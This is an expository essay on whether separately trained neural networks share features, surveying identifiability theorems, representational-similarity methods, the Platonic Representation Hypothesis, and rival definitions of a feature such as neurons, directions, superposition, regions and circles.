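$$\mathbf{L}^{\top} f(x) = \mathbf{L}'^{\top} f'(x), \quad\text{so}\quad f(x) = \mathbf{M} f'(x) \;\text{ with }\; \mathbf{M} = (\mathbf{L}^{\top})^{-1}\mathbf{L}'^{\top}$$

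The same matrix **M** works for every text, so a direction that separates English text from other text in one model has a counterpart in the other that can be computed from **M**. **M** does not necessarily preserve lengths or angles, so two features at right angles in one model may not be at right angles in the other.

The theorem assumes that the two models have the same vocabulary and the same number of entries in f(x), and that they assign exactly the same probabilities. At least one model must also satisfy a diversity condition, which requires that its activation vectors, and the differences between its token vectors, extend in all d directions. This condition is plausible for language models because they have many more tokens than dimensions. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens. The theorem covers only the last layer, and exact agreement is an ideal that training would reach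 with unlimited data and computation. In experiments, Roeder and colleagues found that larger models and datasets came closer to it.

Marconato and colleagues remove the diversity condition and the requirement that the models have equally many dimensions. Suppose the activation vectors have three entries, but the token vectors differ only in the first two. The third entry then adds the same amount to every token's score, which doesn't affect the probabilities, so two equivalent models can differ in that entry in any way, including nonlinearly. Marconato and colleagues prove that, once such parts are discarded, two models give the same probabilities if and only if an invertible linear map, together with a matching map for the token vectors, connects the parts that remain.

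They then ask which properties all equivalent models share. Take a text followed by the question "Is the text written in English?". In some models, the relevant part of the vector for the text and question together might be a fixed linear function of the vector for the text alone, so that a linear readout from the text's vector predicts the model's answer. If one model represents the question this way, using only the parts of its vectors that affect the probabilities, then every model with the same probabilities does too. This result contradicts premise 3 for the models it covers, because two models with the same probabilities can't differ in whether they have such a representation.

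Marconato and colleagues are cautious about applying this to trained models. The formula above gives every token a nonzero probability, but many sequences never occur in real text, so a model of this form can't match the true distribution exactly. They also note that researchers often observe regularities, such as certain parallel vectors, that equivalent models need not share. Something else, perhaps the architecture or the training algorithm, may narrow the range of solutions.

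### Language models with similar predictions

Two separately trained models almost never produce exactly the same output probabilities, so it matters whether close agreement is enough to make their internal values similar. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that it isn't if agreement is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and training a language model in effect minimises it. It weights each option by its probability, so differences among very unlikely options hardly affect it.

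In one construction, two models each put almost all the probability on the same label for each input, but arrange the labels differently in space. Lengthening the token vectors makes both models more confident and reduces the effect of the arrangement on the probabilities. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between them fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001. The activation vectors did not change, and a measure of linear similarity that ranges from 0 to 1 never rose above 0.001.

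Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One network placed its cluster of trucks between automobiles and ships, and another between automobiles and horses. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but their linear similarity was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because the last layer had just two dimensions, which leaves little room for ten classes, and the KL divergence between the networks was not small (above 1.1). Both networks also gave trucks their own cluster, so they differed more in how they related the classes than in whether they represented trucks.

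In a separate experiment with synthetic data, the same researchers trained networks with hidden layers between 16 and 256 units wide, using twenty seeds for each width. The wider networks had more similar representations and more similar output distributions. The similarity of the outputs was measured with a stricter distance that Nielsen and colleagues had designed. If two networks' outputs are close by this measure, that does limit how much their representations can differ.

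A follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, used a simpler measure, the difference between the models' logits, the scores from which they compute probabilities. If that difference is small enough, the last-layer representations must be close to linear transformations of each other. A small KL divergence also implies a small logit difference if no probability is ever below some minimum τ, but the bound is very loose:

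$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \;\le\; \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\text{KL}}$$

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the bound is at least 23 million times the KL divergence, which is too loose to guarantee anything in practice. In training experiments, "student" networks that learned to imitate a "teacher" by matching its logits preserved more of its linearly readable concepts than those that minimised KL divergence.

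Earlier layers are harder to analyze because the computation between them and the output is nonlinear. Nelson and colleagues prove that if training fixes a model's outputs, it also fixes an intermediate layer up to rotation, reflection and shift, with an error that depends on how much the later layers stretch or compress distances. If the later layers preserve distances exactly, the error is zero. The three-unit networks are far from meeting this condition, since they add three hidden values into one output, which sends (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0) to the same number. Nelson and colleagues say that the condition is difficult to test, but that common training techniques push networks towards it.

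### Whether a model's identity is a convention

Glukhov (2026), in *Position: Model identity in machine learning is a convention, not a property*, asks what makes two trained systems the same system. The question matters partly because the European Union's AI Act requires "identification and traceability of the AI system". He argues that neither behaviour nor internal structure can settle it. Two systems that agree on every test so far may differ on the next one, and permutations, rotations and normalisation give many internal descriptions of the same function, with nothing to single one out. In his view, people who call two models the same must first state which differences they are ignoring. If they rely on internal structure, they need a "gauge fix", a physics term for a rule that picks one representative from a set of equivalent descriptions.

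Glukhov argues that identifying a model by the process that produced it would not solve the problem, since someone must still decide when two training runs count as producing the same system.

Glukhov's demand for an explicit criterion is reasonable, but the symmetries don't show that identity is conventional. Measuring longitude from Greenwich rather than Paris is a convention, but the distance from Rome to Berlin is the same either way. Likewise, we can treat all the weight settings that compute the same function as one object, which Shalizi calls the most that input-output behaviour can identify. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) similarly treats the space of weights divided by its permutation and scaling symmetries as the right thing to study. Which reorderings leave a function unchanged is a mathematical fact, not a choice.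 Glukhov's claim that continuous symmetries leave no privileged internal coordinates is also too broad for ReLU layers, where most rotations change the output.

Training may narrow the options further. Many training programs penalise large weights by adding up the squares of all the weights. In the network for |x|, a unit with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 contributes 1 + 1 = 2 to this penalty, and its rescaled version contributes 4 + ¼. The penalty therefore favours the original, and it also removes idle units. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, all the equivalent networks with the smallest penalty have the same similarity table, however many units they have. This gauge fix comes from the training objective rather than from the person studying the network, although real training may not reach the minimum. The conditions also don't always hold. For a network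 with one output, one condition is that the units' incoming weight vectors are linearly independent, but in each three-unit network they sum to zero. Both networks have a penalty of 7, so the penalty favours neither.

Glukhov has a stronger case when two models compute slightly different functions, since how much difference to tolerate depends on what the models are for. But even if the identity of a whole model is partly a matter of convention, the identity of its features need not be. For example, whether version 2 of the shop's software is "the same program" as version 1 is a matter of convention, but both versions can still contain customer_age.

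### How much unequal numbers prove

Unequal raw values are very weak evidence that two networks lack a common concept, because we should expect them either way. Even if both networks had learned the same feature for dogs, training from different seeds would tend to put it on different units or along different directions. To support the second part of premise 3, a comparison must first allow for the harmless changes, which are reordering and rescaling units in a relu layer, or applying an invertible linear map in the last layer of a language model.

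A difference that remains after this would be meaningful. The three-unit networks prove that one network's hidden layer can contain a distinction that another's lacks, even when the two networks always give the same outputs. How often this happens in large trained networks has to be measured, because the theorems with realistic assumptions mainly cover the last layer.

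## How to tell whether two networks represent the same thing

The philosopher Paul Churchland held that a concept is a position in activation space. This space has one axis for each unit in a layer, so every activation vector is a point in it. *Representation in Neural Networks* (Townsend, 2023) describes one of his examples, a small network that recognised faces. Photographs of faces fell in one region of the space and other pictures in another. The face region had male and female parts, which contained a smaller area for each person. On Churchland's view, two concepts are similar if their positions are close together.

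Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in their 1992 book *Holism* that we can use closeness to compare concepts only within a single space. To compare your concept of a dog with mine, we would first have to know that our two spaces have the same dimensions, which they take to mean that the dimensions stand for the same properties. Whether they do is a question about sameness of meaning, the kind of question Churchland's theory was supposed to answer. Fodor and Lepore called this "surely just the old semantic identity problem back again". Premise 3 raises the same difficulty for features.

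### Comparing distances instead of axes

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that nobody needs to match the dimensions. If what a point represents depends on its distances from other points, two networks represent their inputs in the same way when those distances agree. Their method has three steps:

1. Give both networks the same inputs and record the activation vector for each.
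2. Within each network, compute the distance between every pair of vectors. With m inputs, this gives a list of m(m − 1)/2 distances.
3. Compute the correlation between the two lists. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Shifting, rotating or reflecting a space doesn't change the distances in it, and scaling them all equally doesn't change a correlation, so many of the harmless differences between networks don't affect the result. The networks can also have different numbers of units, because a distance is a single number however many dimensions the space has.

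Laakso and Cottrell tried this on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data for each sample were measurements of light at 12 wavelengths. They encoded the samples in four ways. The "real" encoding scaled each measurement to a number between 0 and 1, the "binary" encoding wrote it as eight binary digits, and the "gaussian" encoding spread it over five units. The "sequential" encoding left out the measurements and gave each sample a serial number from 001 to 627. For each encoding, they trained five networks, each with three hidden units and different random starting weights.

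The 627 samples give 196,251 pairwise distances per network. The correlations between networks trained on the same encoding were all above 0.87. Correlations across the binary, real and gaussian encodings were also above 0.8, and they were somewhat lower when one of the networks had learned from serial numbers.

The agreement across encodings is less surprising because the encodings were already similar. The distances between inputs had a correlation of nearly 1 between the real and gaussian encodings, and about 0.6 between the binary encoding and each of the other two. But the networks did not simply reproduce the input distances. In a second experiment, which trained networks with 3 to 10 hidden units on the real encoding, the hidden distances had an average correlation of 0.93 between networks and only 0.23 with the input distances.

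In the second experiment, the correlation between networks trained on the real encoding and networks trained on serial numbers fell to only about 0.3, although both had learned the same five colour categories. Networks can therefore learn the same categories and still arrange the samples quite differently. Laakso and Cottrell thought that shorter training was the most likely reason for the low correlation.

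### Objections from Fodor and Lepore

Churchland adopted the method as a decisive answer to the 1992 challenge. Fodor and Lepore (1999) replied in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* by imagining two people who agree about Nebraska, except that one believes it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has a dimension that the second person's lacks, which raises the question of how similar their concepts of Nebraska are. Philosophers call this the problem of collateral information, meaning the further beliefs about a thing that vary from person to person. Calvo Garzón (2003) argued in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* that Churchland's supporters could not use the colour networks to solve it. Those networks are a poor test because they all learned the same categories from the same samples and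 had no other information that could differ between them.

Fodor and Lepore also accused Churchland of confusing neural space, where each axis is the activity of one neuron, with semantic space, where each axis is a property, such as being animate. A method that matches brain states between brains with different numbers of neurons may not match what those states mean. They added that a pattern that makes an animal with a small brain flee might not do so if the same neurons were part of a bigger brain, because the pattern's effects depend on what the neurons connect to.

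This is a strong objection to a theory of meaning, but it matters less to interpretability researchers. They label each point with the input that produced it, so they can use the distances to see which inputs a network treats alike, and that is already information about content. The remark about the bigger brain matters more to them, because distances within a layer don't show how later layers use its output.

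Fodor and Lepore also doubted that similarity of meaning could replace sameness of meaning. They required a word to keep its meaning from one phrase to the next, as in premise 4, and a chain of resemblances doesn't preserve meaning. A cat resembles a leopard because both are felines, and a leopard resembles an explosion because both are dangerous, but a cat does not resemble an explosion. Things are always similar in some particular respect, and we can't tell which one from a correlation of 0.93.

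### Networks that agree overall and differ in detail

Townsend repeated the colour experiments with similar results, then trained networks to recognise people in photographs. One set of photographs showed ten people with eight expressions each. For networks with 5 to 25 hidden units, the average correlation over all the photographs was 0.83. When Townsend averaged each person's activation vectors to get one typical point per person, and compared only the distances between those points, the average correlation fell to 0.07. For a second set of photographs, of fifteen people, the two correlations were 0.74 and 0.07.

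This is probably because the first comparison mostly detects clusters. Eighty photographs make 3,160 pairs, of which 280 show the same person twice. If two networks put photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people far apart, their distances will correlate strongly, even if each network has arranged the ten people at random. Training didn't reward any particular arrangement, since each person had a separate output unit. Network size also made a difference. With 80 hidden units, the correlation between typical points was 0.81 for one set of photographs and 0.82 for the other.

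If a concept is defined by its distances from other concepts, as Churchland thought, the smaller networks had almost no concepts in common. Shea (2003) argues in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* that clusters carry the content instead. If so, two networks that each have a cluster for each of the ten people share ten concepts. Shea's criterion is more relevant to premise 3, because a cluster that contains all and only the photographs of one person marks a property regardless of where the other clusters are.

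Mehrer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks classified images about equally well, but the distances between each network's representations of the images differed substantially from network to network in the intermediate and later layers. This is only weak evidence that the networks had different features, since networks with the same features can have different distances if they weight those features differently.

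### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that networks become more alike as they become more capable, even if they learn from different data or for different purposes, or if one learns from pictures and another from text. In their view, the networks converge on a shared statistical model of the world because all their data come from it. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

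Huh and colleagues' best-known test uses 1,024 pictures with captions. A vision model processes the pictures and a language model processes the captions. For each picture-caption pair, the researcher lists the ten other pairs whose pictures the vision model represents most similarly and the ten whose captions the language model represents most similarly, then counts how many pairs are on both lists. If there are three, the score for that pair is 0.3. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 on average, because each list contains 10 of the 1,023 other pairs. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap was larger for more capable language models.

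Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that large models can look alike because of their width and depth, regardless of what they represent. Width matters because centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure that compares all the similarities in one space with all those in another, gives a positive score even to unrelated random vectors, and the score grows with the number of dimensions. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 768 chances for a high score by luck, and deeper models give more.

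To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, recomputed the highest score, and repeated this many times. They then took the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffles exceeded as the new zero:

$$s_{\text{calibrated}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right)$$

For example, if the original score is 0.5 and τ is 0.4, the calibrated score is 0.17. Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are near each other, and found little evidence that models converge on the distances between items. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes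 that the link between performance and similarity is limited to the neighbour measure.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that counting neighbours differs from CKA both in looking only at small regions and in ignoring exact distances, so either difference might explain why their results differ. The paper therefore adds a measure that covers the whole space without using exact distances. It compares the two models' minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect every item. For the same 204 pairs, the overlap between trees also generally increased with model size.

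You et al. then reduced the credit for a shared link if its relative length differed between the models. When a difference of about 10% cut the credit to 37%, the models kept 39.2% of their neighbour score and 34.9% of their tree score. When a difference of about 1% cut the credit by the same amount, they kept 5.8% and 5.5%. The advantage of larger models also shrank, which is more informative than the lower scores because any stricter test lowers scores.

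The result of the neighbour test also depends on the number of items. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the test with collections of up to 15 million items, and examples of agreement among 1,024 items did not hold as the collections grew. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute this at least partly to how the test works. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of a thousand items but the nearest 0.001% of a million, so the larger test requires agreement about much finer differences. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of items, the overlap stayed fairly stable.

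Shi and colleagues also question the other two corrections to the hypothesis. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those shared by the models' trees, so the tree measure mostly repeats the neighbour measure. Taking the highest CKA score over all layers and then calibrating it can remove a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, this turned an upward trend of 0.68 into a downward one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead calibrated CKA at a fixed layer and prepared the data as the original study did, the trend with language-model size kept its direction. They conclude that the question of whether whole spaces converge remains open.

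In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that the trend continues in models newer than those in these studies if the captions are clean and informative enough. They also found that a vision model and a language model agree much less than two models of the same kind.

In all 204 pairs that You and colleagues tested, the two networks shared more neighbours than chance would explain, even when they had learned from different kinds of data. But shared neighbours are weak evidence of shared directions. Suppose one network places the ages from 1 to 100 at equal steps along a straight line, and another places them at equal steps around three quarters of a circle. Every age has the same ten nearest neighbours in both, but only the first network has a single direction that runs from young to old.

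### Translating between networks without paired examples

Text embeddings, the single vectors that some models compute for whole passages, provide evidence that is harder to explain away. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a program called vec2vec to translate one model's embeddings into another's. It learned from a million embeddings from each model, with no passages in common. Training rewarded translations that a second program couldn't distinguish from real embeddings, that returned to the original when translated back, and that preserved the similarities between passages.

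Jha and colleagues translated the embeddings of new passages in batches of 8,192 and checked whether the nearest real embedding in the other model belonged to the same passage. It did for between 82% and practically all of the passages, depending on the pair of models. Pairs among GTE, Stella and E5, which all derive from an earlier model called BERT, matched at least 99% of the time even without translation. Pairs that included GTR or Granite, which derive from other models, are better evidence because they matched practically none of the passages without translation and at least 82% with it.

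The cosine similarity between vec2vec's translations and the correct vectors ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. High scores on this measure are weak evidence of accurate translation. For translation from Granite to GTE, vec2vec scored 0.87, but a simpler method scored 0.85 while matching almost no passages correctly.

The translation also worked less reliably on text unlike the training passages, which came from search questions and Wikipedia answers. On medical records, the share of correct matches fell to 1% for translation from GTR to E5, though it stayed at 100% between GTE and Stella. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it from several random starts and kept the best result.

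Even so, the program could not have matched thousands of new passages by luck. The two collections of embeddings must be similar enough in shape to determine which points correspond, at least when the models learned from the same kind of data for the same purpose. This makes it hard to claim that separately trained networks share nothing that marks a property. But because vec2vec translates whole vectors, the result does not identify the property's feature in either network.

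### Matching distances and different axes

Even a perfect match between two spaces leaves open which parts of them are the features. Here are three networks, each with two hidden units, that represent coloured shapes:

| Object | Network E | Network F | Network G |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (3, 1) |
| red square | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) | (3, −1) |
| blue circle | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) | (−3, 1) |
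| blue square | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) | (−3, −1) |

In network E, the first unit represents colour and the second represents shape. The four objects form the corners of a square. Network F has the same square, rotated by 45 degrees. The first unit of F is positive for red squares, negative for blue circles and zero for the other two objects. The distance between any two objects is the same in both networks (2 along each side of the square and 2.83 along each diagonal), so Laakso and Cottrell's method gives a correlation of exactly 1.

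The distances fit two accounts equally well. In the first, both networks have a feature for colour and a feature for shape, and F spreads each feature over its two units. In the second, both networks have a feature that contrasts red squares with blue circles and another that contrasts red circles with blue squares, and E spreads each feature over its units.

A researcher who already has colour in mind can find it in both networks by subtracting the average vector for blue objects from the average for red ones. This gives a direction in each network, and in F that direction lies halfway between the two axes. Any property that lies along a direction in E also lies along a direction in F, so matching distances do count against the second part of premise 3. But the researcher chose colour, and the match would have preserved the contrast between red squares and blue circles just as well.

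If we remove the labels, as vec2vec does, we can't even be sure which points match. A square fits onto itself in eight ways, counting rotations and reflections, and half of them swap colour with shape. Churchland expected the shapes of real activation spaces to generally fit together in only one way, and the results with text embeddings suggest that he was right about those. A unique fit determines which points in the two spaces correspond, but it doesn't divide either space into features.

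Network G shows the opposite error. It has the same two features as E on the same two units, but its colour values are three times as large, so the correlation between its distances and E's is only 0.56. Changing the first unit would change only the colour in E and G, but both colour and shape in F. Yet if we compared only distances, we would conclude that E represents the objects exactly as F does and quite differently from G.

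Two networks may therefore have the same overall representational space but different features. Laakso and Cottrell showed that we can compare two spaces without first deciding what their dimensions stand for. But to change how a network represents colour without changing how it represents shape, we still have to decide which directions represent each.

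## What inside a network could count as a feature

A researcher might call a direction in a network's activation space a feature, but also a single neuron, a region of that space, or a curve or surface in it. Under Premise 1, a feature must have an address and be recognisable when it recurs, and each candidate meets these requirements differently.

### Single neurons

A neuron can be identified by its layer and its number within that layer. Its position never changes, but what it responds to may differ from one input to the next. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and changing its value affects the network's behaviour for both. If premise 2 is right, every neuron is polysemantic.

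A polysemantic neuron could still respond more selectively to certain properties than a random mixture of neurons would. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested this on 12 language models with 627 sentences. They paired one model with each of the others, and with a copy of itself trained from a different seed. For each neuron in one model of a pair, they found the most correlated neuron in the other, then measured that correlation on held-out sentences. They repeated the matching after randomly rotating one model's activation space, which should make no difference to the correlations if the axes are arbitrary.

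Rotating the axes lowered the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.25, with a drop in all 12 pairs. It also weakened the neurons' correlation with brain activity in people reading the same sentences, and with linguistic properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical. Other rotations matched better than the original axes, so de Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical".

This is compatible with the fact that one can rotate a transformer's residual stream without changing the network's output, because training may still be more likely to produce some rotations than others. One possible reason is that Adam, a common training algorithm, adjusts each coordinate separately. The effect is small. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in a neuron's activity, and most of the correlation remains after rotation. Single neurons are therefore poor candidates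 for most features of a language model, though their axes carry some information.

A neuron can also look polysemantic because the researcher lacks the relevant concept. A comment on the post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of someone who knows little thermodynamics studying a direction that tracks entropy.

### Directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent properties as directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, state it as:

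$$f(x) = \sum_i z_i(x)\, a_i$$

Here f(x) is the activation vector for a text x, zᵢ(x) is the degree to which the text has property i, and aᵢ is a fixed vector. The vector aᵢ is the feature. Suppose "about dogs" has the vector (1, 0) and "in French" has the vector (0.6, 0.8). A text that scores 2 for dogs and 1 for French then has the activation vector:

$$2\,(1,\,0) + 1\,(0.6,\,0.8) = (2.6,\,0.8)$$

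The feature for dogs is the same feature each time it appears because it adds a multiple of the same vector, whatever else the text is about.

The best vector for reading a feature may differ from the one used to write it. The dot product of (2.6, 0.8) with the dog vector, (1, 0), is 2.6, which is higher than the correct value of 2 because the French vector overlaps with the dog vector. The dot product with (1, −0.75) is exactly 2 because that vector is at right angles to the French vector.

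Garg and colleagues prove that a feature's read and write vectors can be almost at right angles. They start with nearly perpendicular vectors, one per feature, then add one long vector to all the write vectors and a different long vector to all the read vectors. If the added vectors are three times as long as the originals, the write vectors for any two features have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Each write vector has a similarity of only about 0.1 with its own read vector, yet every feature remains readable. A researcher who compared write vectors by their angles could easily mistake two features for one. This can't happen if all the vectors have lengths close to 1.

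### Superposition

Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, but a network can store three features in them if the directions overlap:

$$a_1=(1,\,0),\quad a_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\quad a_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

These vectors have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. The first unit helps represent all three features, and the second helps represent two. To read a feature, we take the dot product of its vector with the activation vector and replace negative results with zero.

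| Active features | Activation vector | Dot products | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| first only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| first and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If only one feature is active, the threshold at zero removes the interference and the reading is exact. If two features are equally active, we can still tell which ones they are, but each appears at half its strength. Three equally active features cancel out, so the result is the same as if none were active.

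With more dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller. Suppose no two vectors have a dot product larger than 0.01 and no feature has a strength above 1. Ten other active features can then change a reading by at most 0.1, but a hundred could change it by 1, which is as much as the feature itself contributes at full strength. Garg and colleagues prove that the number of features a layer can hold in this way grows exponentially with its dimensions, provided that few are active at once. The number of dimensions needed grows roughly with the square of the number of active features. If later layers could read features nonlinearly, it would grow only roughly in proportion to the number of active features.

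Distributed storage is therefore compatible with discrete items even if the items' directions are not at right angles, as long as few items are active at once. But the items are then separable only to a degree, and they become less separable as more of them are active.

All this shows what networks could do, but Barez and colleagues point out that superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models, and that polysemantic neurons don't prove it. In some experiments, neurons became polysemantic even when there were enough of them for each feature to have its own.

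### Regions

Each relu unit in the later layers is either on or off, and its value is zero when it is off. The boundaries between on and off divide a layer's activation space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within a region, the same later units are on, so the rest of the network computes one linear function plus a constant. On the polytope view, a feature is one of these regions or a group of them. A region is identified by which units are on, and it occurs again whenever another input turns on the same units. For example, the two-unit network for |x| has one region where x is positive and another where it is negative.

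Regions are usually too small to match familiar properties. Ten units have up to 1,024 combinations of on and off, so two photographs of the same dog may well fall in different regions. A researcher then has to decide which regions to group together.

The essay *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* discusses a looser definition, in which a feature is a class of inputs that the network treats similarly. Its example is a model that sorts twenty pictures of red and blue eggs and cubes. We could describe one of the model's layers with two features (colour and shape), four (one for each kind of object) or twenty (one for each picture), and all three descriptions would fit these pictures. The essay argues that the four classes are useful for testing, since someone could check the model's behaviour on each class instead of on every picture. But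 it acknowledges that a description based on features the network doesn't use will probably generalise differently from the network.

Two networks can also divide their inputs into the same regions but store different information in them. In the pair of three-unit networks with reversed incoming weights, each unit in one network turns on where its counterpart turns off, so both networks have the same six regions, but only one of them records which of two positive inputs is larger.

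The polytope view also needs sharp boundaries, and many language models, including GPT-2, use smooth functions in place of relu.

### Circles and other curves

If a network placed the days of the week in order along one direction, Sunday would be farther from Monday than any other day, although the two are neighbours. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days on a circle, and the months too. An idealised version places day k, counting from Monday as 0, at:

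$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78), so you can't tell them apart from the first coordinate alone. Adding two days means turning two sevenths of the way around the circle, whatever the starting day.

Engels and colleagues call a feature with several dimensions irreducible if it can't be split into lower-dimensional features that are independent or never occur together. The circle's two coordinates are not independent, because their squares always add up to 1, and both are nonzero for every day except Monday. Colour and shape in network E do vary independently, so we can treat their two-dimensional space as two separate features.

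The equation for the linear representation hypothesis still holds for the circle, with the cosine and sine of the day's angle as z₁ and z₂. But changing only one of them moves the activation vector off the circle, usually to a point that represents no day. The network therefore represents "Tuesday" by an angle in a particular plane. A circle in another layer or network could count as the same feature if it has the same days in the same order, even if rotated.

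This candidate is too permissive, since we can draw a closed curve through any seven points. Evidence that the network uses the circle is more convincing than its shape alone. Engels and colleagues found arithmetic tasks with days and months that the models solve using these circles. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a group of neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that adds using circles for days, months and numbers. Individual neurons had similar periodic patterns of activity across these tasks, and changing positions on the circles changed the model's behaviour.

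### Modular addition

Modular addition is arithmetic on a clock, where nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. Small networks can learn it, and researchers can check their answers on every possible input. The same essay that discusses the eggs and cubes describes how researchers changed their minds about one layer of such a network, which represents numbers by the sines and cosines of angles. A network can add two angles with this identity:

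$$\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b$$

The identity requires multiplication, which a relu unit can't do directly. The researchers first checked all the inputs and concluded that the layer multiplied sines and cosines, though they could not explain how. Later, the essay's author suggested that the layer approximates two squares and subtracts one from the other:

$$xy=\frac{(x+y)^2}{4}-\frac{(x-y)^2}{4}$$

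More recent work found that the layer instead approximates a trigonometric integral. Someone looking for the two squares as features would therefore have been looking for quantities the layer doesn't compute.

An influential study argued that transformers learn two unrelated mechanisms for modular addition, called Clock and Pizza. If so, modular addition would be a counterexample to the idea that networks trained on the same data find the same solution. In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues reinterpret Clock and Pizza as instances of one mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes an abstract algorithm that also covers deeper networks.

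All three accounts of the layer keep the representation by sines and cosines, so these reinterpretations don't show that the networks lack features. They show that two networks can seem to have nothing in common under one description and share a mechanism under another, which weakens any argument for premise 3 that relies on a single description. They also call for caution about language models, where nobody can check every input. According to the essay, the only features anyone can definitively call a network's true units of computation come from small models trained on tasks like this one.

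### The strong feature hypothesis

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, then an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis from a strong one. The weak version, which Smith considers well supported, is that networks represent many properties as directions. The strong version is that networks represent everything as directions. Researchers often add that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand. If both claims were true, a long enough list of features would fully describe a model, and someone could make the model safe by checking every item.

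Smith doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts for directions to represent. Dogs could be one concept or many, one for each breed, and "greyhound" could be a separate feature or a variation on "dog". A method that keeps searching for more features could list every combination of colour and shape as a separate feature, even in a network that represents the two separately.

He also argues that some features may have no meaning in terms of the input or output. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and nobody could understand the counter without understanding the program. This is a good argument against requiring every feature to have a familiar name, but not against features being discrete, since a counter is as discrete as customer_age.

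Smith claims that a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it, which affects Premise 1 more directly. In small language models, he found directions that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in a particular kind of sentence. Many of these directions seemed to have a more specific role when he looked at the texts that activated them most strongly. A label based on those texts would have missed what the direction did in the sentences he studied.

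Finally, a system may know something without representing it explicitly. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and illustrates it with AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. If AlphaZero prefers a move because of a very long search, it may have no internal item that represents its reasons. The example is weaker as evidence about language models because AlphaZero's search is separate from its network. Smith says he would be surprised to find such a search, in the literal sense, inside a language model's weights. Still, a network might follow the rules of chess through many small habits without storing any rule.

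A commenter on Smith's essay objected that existing methods can't distinguish between the strong hypothesis being false and its being true with features people can't understand. Smith replied that a structure would count against the hypothesis if it had a clear function but didn't fit the model of separate directions, and cited the circular features. He added that people could save the hypothesis by loosening the definition of "feature", but that this would make it much weaker. Another reader suggested that a transformer's nonlinear layers were already counterexamples. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward interpretation, though *Toy Models of Superposition* had raised the possibility of describing these layers approximately in terms of directions.

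A third reader gave two reasons to expect networks to use directions in some places. A layer that has to combine several items benefits from keeping them in separate subspaces, and a flat boundary between two decisions has a single direction perpendicular to it. Smith thought the question was ultimately empirical and that the best reason to believe in linear features was the many examples people had found.

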